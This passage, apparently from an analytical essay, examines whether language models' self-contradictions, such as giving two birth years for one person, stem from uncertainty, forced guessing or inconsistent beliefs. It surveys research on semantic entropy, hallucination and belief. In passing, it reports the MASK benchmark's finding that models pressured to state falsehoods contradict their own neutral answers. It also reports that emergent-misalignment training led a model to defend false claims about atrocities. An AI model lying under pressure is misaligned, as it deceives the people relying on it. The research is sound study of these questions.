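Recall that, if answer i has a probability of p_i, two independent draws differ with a probability of

P(conflict) = 1 − Σ p_i²

For the three birth years, this is 1 − (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.655. A model with coherent credences would therefore contradict itself about Freeman in almost two thirds of pairs.

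The chance is even higher when there are more possible answers. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates would give two different dates 99.7% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, and it gave three wrong answers: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

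Even mild uncertainty produces many contradictions. A model that puts 90% probability on one answer and 10% on another for every fact would contradict itself in 18% of pairs. This is close to ChatGPT's 17.7%, although that figure counts sentences, which can have more than one pair.

But these contradictions depend on the random choice. A model that had the same credences but always gave its most probable answer would write 1955 every time. If random choice is the main cause of contradictions, most of them should disappear when the tester turns off the randomness.

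### What happens at a temperature of 0

Mündler and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on ChatGPT. They generated the second sentence at temperature 0 and varied the temperature of the original description. The second column below shows how often the invented credences would produce conflicting birth years for Freeman in the same setup. The other columns show what the judge found across all sentences.

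| Temperature of the description | Conflicts expected from the invented credences | Sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 17.8% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 17.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 18.3% | 83.4% |

The expected percentages are high because they describe a single very uncertain fact, so only their trend is comparable with the real results. They fall to zero at a temperature of 0 because both sentences then contain the most probable year. The share of sentences that the judge flagged barely changed. Multiplying it by the precision gives about 15.3% at a temperature of 1 and 14.6% at 0, a difference no larger than the variation among the other rows.

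Random draws therefore can't explain most of ChatGPT's contradictions. They may explain more of those from Llama2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, which generated both sentences at a temperature of 1.0 and were not tested in this experiment. The result at temperature 0 may also rest on fewer distinct texts than the results at other temperatures, because several descriptions of the same entity would be nearly identical.

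### Near-ties

Uncertainty could still be the cause, because the two sentences come from different prompts. If two answers are nearly tied, a small change in the prompt can reverse their order. Suppose the credences are 0.40 for 1955 and 0.35 for 1960 when ChatGPT writes the description, but 0.37 and 0.38 when it reads the gap-filling prompt:

| Year | Description prompt | Gap-filling prompt |
|---|---|---|
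| 1955 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1960 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1957 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answer at a temperature of 0 | 1955 | 1960 |

In this example, removing the randomness raises the conflict rate from about 66% to 100%, even though no credence has moved by more than 0.03.

The further apart the probabilities of two answers are, the larger the effect a change of prompt must have to reverse their order. If the model gives two years probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the change has to shift the odds between them by a factor of just over 1.14. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the factor has to be more than 19. If changes of prompt usually have small effects, contradictions at a temperature of 0 should therefore be concentrated among facts about which the model is uncertain.

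This argument is an inference from the settings Mündler and colleagues published, not one they make themselves, and they did not report the probabilities that would confirm it. The two prompts differ enough to make it plausible. The gap-filling prompt adds several instructions and three worked examples, about Douglas Adams, Kanye West and Angela Merkel. None of this is evidence about when Freeman was born, so an ideal reasoner's credences wouldn't change. A shift of 0.03 is an inconsistency, but a much smaller one than it appears from the two sentences.

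A coherent model could contradict itself without changing its credences if the two sentences give different amounts of detail. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to August 15, 1955, 0.20 to March 2, 1960, and 0.20 to June 9, 1960, and spreads the rest thinly over dates in other years. Its most probable full date is August 15, 1955, but its most probable year is 1960, at 0.40. The original sentence about Freeman gave a full date, and the gap-filling prompt encouraged a shorter answer. A model that named its most probable answer each time would produce the pair that ChatGPT wrote.

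At a temperature of 0, about 14.6% of sentences had a confirmed contradiction, or roughly 9% of pairs if each of these sentences had only one. If the change of prompt reverses half of all near-ties, about 18% of the facts would have to be nearly tied to explain all of these contradictions. That seems possible for a test set that includes obscure footballers and a minor Austrian hockey season, but nobody has measured how many are.

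### Guesses that the prompt requires

Under the gap-filling prompt, the model's sentence "must fill the gap". A person with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would normally say they weren't sure, but the model has to name a year. A contradiction may then show only that the model had no good answer.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would often be in this position. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If it hasn't seen the birthday in its training data, or has seen it only once among billions of other details, it may have little to go on. For facts of this kind, they prove a lower bound on the error rate after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

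error rate ≥ singleton rate − δ − small terms

The singleton rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It indicates how much the model has never seen. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to keep meeting new ones. δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the data, and the small terms shrink as the training set and the number of possible wrong answers grow. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

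*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a simpler version without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". Both results are about false statements, but they are relevant to contradictions because a calibrated model that lacks the information it needs has to spread its probability over many answers, so two random draws will usually differ.

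Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a credence of 0.40 in the answer 1955, guessing earns 0.40 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing scores higher than abstaining at any credence above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

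They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charging t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with credence p in its best answer then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a mistake costs one point, so guessing 1955 is worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the model does better by abstaining.

This argument explains why a model guesses, but it explains less well why two guesses differ. Under right-or-wrong grading, the best strategy is to give the most probable answer, and a model that did so with stable credences would make the same guess each time. A contradiction would still require a random draw, a prompt that reverses the order of two almost equally probable answers, or a change in the level of detail.

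The evidence for the argument is also mostly mathematical. Vempala, in a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". It has since passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). But the paper doesn't measure how many contradictions would disappear if models could decline to answer.

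Permission to abstain probably helps some models much more than others. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for three models released in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is presumably the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining. It can't be a share of all questions, because the site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%. Although these figures are second-hand and newer models have replaced all three, they suggest that a test without an abstention option would misrepresent Claude more than GPT-5.5.

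OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the same research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A gap-filling prompt removes that option, so it can make a model that would normally abstain look as unreliable as one that would guess.

### Measuring the spread directly

A single pair is a poor measure of uncertainty. With the invented credences, two random draws agree 34.5% of the time, and a tester who saw only an agreeing pair would find nothing wrong. Asking the same question many times gives a much better estimate, but the tester then has to decide which answers count as the same, such as "He was born in 1955" and "His birth year was 1955".

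Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A language model decides this, with the question as context.
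3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

The result is the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

If testers can't see the model's probabilities, they can estimate P(c) by the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy of the three birth years is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. For credences of 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.20. Entropy and the conflict formula are different measures of the same spread, and both are zero when every answer means the same thing.

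Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model to assess its best answer after seeing alternatives. So a large share of these models' errors came with visible disagreement between samples, although the models answered without the source passages that would have made the questions easier.

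Farquhar and colleagues also applied semantic entropy to 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. Regenerated sentences were often about something else, as they are with a continuation prompt, so they had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they calculated the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were likely to be true.

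Semantic entropy can be too high when answers differ only in detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error. A judge looking for contradictions would have accepted both answers. For birth dates and birthplaces, a tester would do better to group compatible answers or ask for a fixed level of detail.

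Low entropy doesn't mean that an answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues look for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method doesn't help with mistakes that a model repeats, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues measured.

High entropy also does not show that a model lacks stable beliefs. A model whose credences are always 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gives incompatible answers to one question because its credences are spread out. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which describes a more recent measure of the same kind, however, takes such answers as a sign that there is no stable underlying belief. A tester has to change the prompt to find out whether credences are stable, and semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues measured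 it uses only one prompt.

### Telling uncertainty and inconsistency apart

A tester can distinguish uncertainty from inconsistency by sampling many answers to each of two prompts. If the model is uncertain, its answers should vary in roughly the same proportions under both prompts. If it is inconsistent in a stronger sense, it should give stable, confident, but opposite answers to the two prompts.

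Let p_i be the share of answers that give year i under one prompt, and q_i the share under the other. The chance that an answer to one prompt conflicts with an answer to the other is 1 − Σ p_i q_i. This splits exactly into two parts:

1 − Σ p_i q_i = ½[(1 − Σ p_i²) + (1 − Σ q_i²)] + ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)²

The part in square brackets, once halved, is the average disagreement within each prompt. The last term measures how far the change of prompt moves the answers. The calculation gives very different results for two models that look identical at a temperature of 0:

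| Model | Shares under one prompt | Shares under the other | Conflict within prompts | Conflict between prompts | At a temperature of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly tied | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.25 | 65.6% | 65.7% | Always conflicts |
| Confident and opposed | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 9.5% | 90.5% | Always conflicts |

Changing the prompt adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the nearly tied model's existing disagreement, but accounts for 81 of the confident model's 90.5 points. Real models will probably have facts of both kinds, so the tester should do this for each fact and report how many fall near each extreme.

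A few samples can be enough to identify the clear cases. If a model's credences in three years are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the chance that five answers in a row name the same year is under 2%. So if all five answers are 1955 under one prompt and 1960 under the other, widely spread credence is very unlikely to be the explanation. Milder uncertainty takes more samples to rule out, because a model with 80% credence in one answer gives it five times in a row about a third of the time.

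The prompts have to ask for the same thing. A request to describe Freeman won't always produce his birth year, and when it does, the year may be part of a full date. Two differently worded questions that ask only for the year would avoid both problems. The tester could then add the original gap-filling prompt as a third, to see whether its instructions change the answers.

### Letting the model decline

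Another way to test for uncertainty is to repeat the gap-filling prompt but let the model answer "unknown." Contradictions that came from forced guesses should mostly disappear, while a confident model should keep giving its two opposite answers.

A confidence threshold makes the result easier to interpret. Two contradictory answers can't both have a credence above 0.5, because their credences can't add up to more than 1. So if both prompts instruct the model to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, a model that follows the instruction and has coherent, stable credences can't answer 1955 to one prompt and 1960 to the other. In the near-tie above, it would abstain both times.

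The weakness of this approach is that the model may not follow the instruction, as DeepSeek-V3 evidently didn't when it answered the birthday question. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by raising the threshold and seeing whether accuracy and error rates change as they should. A tester would need to run this check first, on questions with known answers, because a contradiction above the threshold might otherwise mean only that the model ignores thresholds.

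### Using the model's confidence

Measuring the model's confidence would take less computation than sampling dozens of answers. The tester could ask the model to state a probability or look up the probability of the tokens that make up the year. The model's credences conflict if it gives 1955 a probability of 0.9 under one prompt and 1960 a probability of 0.9 under the other, but not if the figures are 0.40 and 0.38.

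Some recent evidence supports using stated probabilities to measure a model's credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models cases such as a patient who might have chronic kidney disease and asked 16 questions about each, including how likely the disease was and whether to test for it. They inferred a single credence for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the best models, one stated probability predicted an answer over 90% as well as a credence inferred from all the other answers. It was much less informative for weak models.

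Smolin and Wilder also show that answers can look incompatible even when they come from the same credence. They described the same decision as a probability threshold, as a set of penalties for mistakes, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was a bet, so they could refuse a bet and accept an equivalent choice without changing their estimate of the risk. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. However, the cases were yes-or-no questions with the evidence in the prompt, and recalling a birth year from training might work differently.

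Stated confidence and token probabilities can also differ. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models the results of coin tosses and measured both the probability the models gave to heads as the next word and their stated estimate for future tosses. With 64 tosses, the next-word probability from Llama-3.1-8B followed the share of heads fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. The stated estimates of the three smallest models hardly followed it, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32, while those of one larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a slope of 0.97. For a small model, the conclusion could therefore depend on which kind of confidence the tester used.

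Even an accurate credence doesn't show how easily it would change. Li and colleagues point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more. Similarly, two models could both assign 1955 a probability of 0.60, and a slight hint in the prompt might change one model's estimate but not the other's. This is another reason to vary the prompt rather than rely on a single measurement.

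Later training may distort token probabilities as well. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A chat model might therefore give a year a probability of 0.95 when such answers are right far less often. Its answers would look stable and confident even if it had little information to support them. If a tester found two opposite answers at 0.95, this would show that the model's probabilities conflict, but not that it had good grounds for either answer.

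With reasoning models, the tester also has to repeat the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that has reasoned to the answer 1955 may give that year a token probability near 1, even though it would have reached 1960 on another run. Sampling only the final sentence would therefore make an uncertain model look confident, and two such runs could easily be mistaken for stable, opposite answers.

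## Whether the sentences express beliefs

Suppose a tester has ruled out uncertainty as the cause of a contradiction. The model always gives 1955 as Freeman's birth year in response to one prompt and always gives 1960 in response to another. It is tempting to say that the model believes both. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model asserts each sentence.
2. An assertion expresses a belief.
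3. The same believer makes both assertions.

If all three hold, something believes two claims that can't both be true. But each is easier to doubt for a model filling gaps than for a person giving two answers in conversation.

### Assertion and role-play

People often produce sentences without asserting them. An actor who says "I killed the king" is not confessing, and a student who completes "The war ended in ___" on a worksheet may only be guessing. The gap-filling prompt resembles both cases because it gives the model the role of someone writing a description and requires an answer.

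Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should understand everything a chatbot writes as role-play. A chatbot is a language model with a prompt that sets the scene and describes the chatbot's part, much like the opening of a play. The model then continues the text as such a character would be likely to, based on its training data. On this view there is no "true voice" behind the part, so it makes little sense to speak literally of the chatbot's beliefs, or to say that it lies or makes an honest mistake, though it can make things up.

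Their clearest example is the game of 20 questions. A user asks ChatGPT to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start. Unless the model writes one down, for example in hidden reasoning, it only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all of them. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start.

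The two birth years for Freeman may have arisen in the same way, since each fits the text before it. But the game has no fact for the model to get right, whereas Freeman has a real birth year, which may have appeared in the training data. For well-known facts, regenerating the answer rarely changes it. Shanahan and colleagues themselves expect a chatbot that plays a helpful assistant to answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France.

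They extend the account to stable mistakes. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 might name France as the champions. They describe this apparently honest mistake as the model playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. If the account fits stable answers as easily as unstable ones, no pattern of answers could refute it. It is better to treat it as advice on how to talk about models, which is roughly how they present it.

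A narrower, testable claim is that a model will drop a sentence it produced in a role as soon as someone questions it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and Aristotle. They collected false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They put a claim into the model's side of a conversation, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

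The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of extra training. Open Character Training uses a short written constitution to teach a model a character's voice and worldview. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

| Extra training | False claims tested | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
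|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Those the character would accept | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Those the character would accept | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 13 categories, many of them about atrocities or harm | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers played its characters convincingly, giving details such as the character's name and birthplace in 98% of its replies to questions about its identity. But when challenged, it usually gave up the character's false beliefs, often while staying in the role. So a model can state something fluently in the first person and not treat it as true a moment later.

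Sturgeon and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on 300 answers raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training raised them by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities, the most affected group, by 0.28. The probe scores weakly predicted which claims the model would defend. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to anything like belief.

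The challenge also has a weakness, because someone who believes a claim may reasonably waver on hearing that many experts disagree. Even when a claim was true and one its character would accept, the model trained on 300 answers defended it only 65% of the time. Its 14% rate for false claims is still low, but the right comparison is 65% rather than 100%.

A tester could use both follow-ups on each sentence of a contradictory pair. After the model writes that Freeman was born in 1955, the tester could challenge the year and then ask how old Freeman turned in 1975. If the model defends 1955 and answers 20 after one prompt, but defends 1960 and answers 15 after the other, the two sentences are more than exercises. If it drops either year as soon as it is challenged, there is little reason to call that sentence an assertion. The tester would also need to challenge birth years that the model gives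 consistently, to learn how often it backs down even on those.

### Moore's paradox

When people assert something, they present themselves as believing it. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but the speaker asserts that it is raining and then denies believing it. Reading the same sentence aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because the reader isn't asserting it.

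Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise this. They told each model that a speaker named Robin had sincerely made a statement and asked whether it made sense. Like people, the models overall rated sentences like Moore's as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than flat contradictions such as "The gate is closed, but it isn't." When Robin instead read the claim from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 points for those that didn't. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

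The models' answers therefore reflect the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models get there by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say a sentence u in each of 12 situations s, written S(u | s). In a separate prompt, they had it rate how likely she was to be in each situation given that she had said the sentence, written L(s | u). If the model worked out the second from the first, the ratings should satisfy

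L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

where P(s) is how likely the situation was to begin with. In particular, the model should rule out any situation in which it thinks Robin would never say the sentence.

The models' answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe that it is. Most of the models predicted that she would call it unsafe and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when asked what situation that sentence might have come from, many of the same models accepted this one. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. With it, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Some families mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly apply a memorized rule about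 Moore's paradox.

Most of the models also predicted that Robin would assert what she believes, even when it goes against her evidence. They have evidently learned that people's assertions express beliefs. But these questions were all about Robin, so they don't show that a model's own sentences express beliefs. A model could describe the norm perfectly and still fill a gap with a year it has no view about.

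*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models often write statements that conflict with their other answers. The researchers first used prompts that pressured models to state something false, then asked neutral questions about the same matter to find out what the models believed. Ten leading models of early 2025 contradicted their own neutral answers in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. When a follow-up question removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 84% of cases.

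A gap-filling prompt gives the model no reason to deceive anyone, so we shouldn't expect many of the model's sentences to be lies. However, one type of prompt in the benchmark gives the model a draft containing false statements and asks it to continue. A gap-filling prompt can accidentally do the same when the text before the gap is wrong. The model may then write whatever fits the text, even if it would answer a neutral question differently.

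### Inconsistent belief or no belief

Even if the model seems to reaffirm each sentence when asked follow-up questions, we still need some idea of what it takes for a model to believe something.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) use a fairly undemanding standard for belief. They treat a belief as a state that stores information, separate from any desire or goal, and expect a system with beliefs to respond to new information and show some logical consistency. These properties come in degrees. Hase and colleagues warn that a stricter standard would exclude much of what people earnestly say they believe.

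The models tested had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their scores are of historical interest. They gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and only 25.8% of the time on another. It is still useful to know that, on the easier set, the models were consistent 92% of the time when their original answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. If this holds for larger models, contradictions will tend to occur where there is least reason to credit the model with a belief.

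Inferring inconsistent beliefs from inconsistent answers is a problem because a system must be somewhat consistent before we can credit it with beliefs at all. Each contradiction makes the system slightly less consistent, which weakens the case that it has beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this explicit. They look for beliefs inside a model, because we can't pay it to bet on its opinions as we can with people, but we can inspect its activations. In their account, a belief is an internal mark that tags a claim as true or false, or with some level of confidence. They propose four standards, all of them matters of degree:

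- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks roughly obey logic and probability, and they don't change when someone rewords a claim.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the marks help to determine what the model writes.

In defending this project, they also answer the common objection that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we track the truth, at least about some things, because it helps. A model might track the truth because it helps to predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

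In the Freeman example, we would want to know how the model marks "born in 1955" under each prompt. If it marks this as true both times but writes 1960 once, its belief is stable and the sentence with 1960 fails to express it. If the mark changes with the prompt, the model fails the coherence standard on this point. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar case where a model treats two wordings of one fact about numbers very differently, and ask, "What does the LLM really believe?" They offer no answer, because there may be no belief to find in such a case.

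No one can yet make this measurement reliably. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested an existing probe that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. If a mark seems to change with the prompt, the cause may therefore be a fault in the probe.

Whether the model has beliefs about Freeman depends largely on what else it says about him. If it consistently describes him as an MIT professor who works on computer vision, and only his birth year changes, we can reasonably call this an error within an otherwise coherent picture. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can make sense of someone's mistakes only against a background of largely true and coherent beliefs. If Freeman's employer and research field also change from prompt to prompt, there is no such background,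 and it is better to say that the model has no beliefs about him.

In a simpler approach, Ren and colleagues' benchmark repeats a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, adds two indirect questions about the same matter. If the answers disagree, they count the model as having "no belief". Under this rule, a model that gives both 1955 and 1960 in reply to neutral questions has no belief about Freeman's birth year, rather than inconsistent beliefs. Larger models pass this check more often.

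The rule suits a test for lying. A lie conflicts with what the speaker believes, so the test needs one definite belief to compare with each statement. But the rule can't help us decide whether models have inconsistent beliefs, because it excludes them by definition.

The rule's result also depends on how much the questions vary. The uncertain model from the previous section has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for three birth years. Three random answers from it agree only 12% of the time (0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³), so a tester using the rule will usually conclude that it has no belief. If the tester repeats a single wording, the model that puts 0.95 on one year under one prompt and 0.95 on another year under a second prompt gives three matching answers 86% of the time. The tester would then conclude that it believes the year is 1955, or 1960, depending on the wording they picked. If one of the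 three questions uses the other wording, the answers all match only about 5% of the time.

### One believer or two

A model that gives two different birth years in response to two prompts may not hold inconsistent beliefs. The text in front of the model changes between the prompts, and the beliefs may belong to the model together with that text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change, which seems to make the case for inconsistency stronger than it would be for a person who gives two different years an hour apart and may have changed their mind.

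Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, a set of weights, from an instance, a model plus the particular text it is working from. Others have suggested something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain persona. Smolin and Wilder use a behavioural idea of belief, in which a system has a belief if attributing one to it predicts what it does. For the most capable models they tested, a single inferred credence correctly ranked the model's answers to other questions about 80% to 95% of the time. This supports talk of beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether they belong to the model, the instance or something in between.

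The experiment from the previous section, in which about half of the variation in a model's probability estimates came from its reasoning, bears on whether the sentences express beliefs. The model produced separate pieces of reasoning, and several answers were sampled from each. In one set of cases, the model read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. It then reasoned about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without having to commit to a number.

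Smolin and Wilder also tested whether answers from one branch could predict answers from another. The model's probability estimates predicted its decisions, such as whether to vote a player out, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both answers came from the same reasoning, but they usually had some success even when the reasoning differed.

In these results, instances of one model seem to start from shared beliefs and then drift apart as they reason. Evidence from one branch helps predict another, which it shouldn't if each instance formed its beliefs independently. But it still matters which branch the evidence came from, and it wouldn't if only the model had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled the question, and they ran the branching experiment on only two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2.

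Different instances wrote the two Freeman sentences. The one that wrote 1960 did not have the sentence with 1955 in its prompt, because the gap-filling prompt leaves it out. If beliefs belong to instances, the pair is a disagreement between two instances with the same training, and each may be consistent.

This reply is more convincing for Werewolf than for Freeman. Two instances that reason differently about a transcript can reach different conclusions for good reasons, as two jurors can. But neither the gap-filling prompt nor the original request contains evidence about when Freeman was born, so each instance must rely on the weights they share or on its own text. If they reach firm and opposite answers, the fault lies in the model, even if no single instance believes both. It may be most accurate to say that the model tends to form one belief in one setting and a conflicting belief in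 another.

A contradiction within one text would avoid the problem. When GPT-4 gave two dates for the start of François Richard's time as Archbishop of Paris, a single instance produced both, and the first date was still in its context when it wrote the second. Cases like this are the place to start looking for one believer with two incompatible beliefs, but the method of paired sentences doesn't collect them.

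### Inconsistent beliefs in people

Inconsistent beliefs would not make models unusual. People have them too, and sometimes for good reasons.

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. These beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable to hold them. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

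The preface paradox doesn't excuse a contradictory pair, because it depends on having many claims. If n claims can't all be true, at most n − 1 of them are true, so coherent credences in them add up to at most n − 1 and average at most 1 − 1/n. For the 300 claims and the preface together, the limit is 0.997, so the author can be nearly certain of each. For two claims it is 0.5, so nobody with coherent credences can be confident of both 1955 and 1960.

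An example in a 1982 paper by David Lewis is much closer to the Freeman pair. Lewis had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the conflict because he never used all three beliefs at once. He described his beliefs as broken into fragments that guided him in different situations. Each fragment was consistent and was useful in the situations where it guided him.

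A model that stands by 1955 after one prompt and by 1960 after another would fit this description well, provided each answer guides the model's other answers in its own setting, as Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway guided him. The follow-up questions that Sturgeon and colleagues used could show whether it does. When Lewis put his beliefs together, he corrected them and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast to southwest. A model that sees both of its sentences may also recognise the conflict and settle on one year. But the comparison with Lewis fails here, because the model's weights stay the same and the next user who sends the two original prompts can get 1955 and 1960 again.

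## Whether other consistency tests agree

We can't measure a model's consistency directly, as we can a person's height. Social scientists call such a hidden quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal checks of construct validity come from psychological testing, which measures hidden quantities such as personality.

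We can ask whether the self-contradiction rate stays the same when someone repeats the test, agrees with other tests of consistency (convergent validity), and differs from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if two tests measure the same thing, their results should share some signal beyond each test's own errors.

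A test can fail these checks even if its questions look sensible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell from the text. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model can get such items wrong just by reasoning badly.

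The self-contradiction rate could have a similar problem, since it might mostly measure how much a model knows about obscure people rather than how consistent the model is.

### How stable the rate is

Mündler and colleagues came closest to repeating the test when they varied the temperature, and ChatGPT's contradiction rate barely changed. But the rate fell by more than two thirds when they replaced the gap-filling prompt with a request to continue the text, so it seems stable only if the prompt stays the same.

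Small differences between models may also be due to chance. ChatGPT's 90 descriptions contained about 864 sentences, so its rate of 17.7% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4's rate was 2 points lower, but the margin of error for that difference is about 3.3 points. Both calculations treat sentences as independent, which they aren't, since each model wrote three descriptions of every entity. The test separates GPT-4 from Vicuna-13B more clearly, since their rates differ by more than 7 points.

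### Rewording and negation

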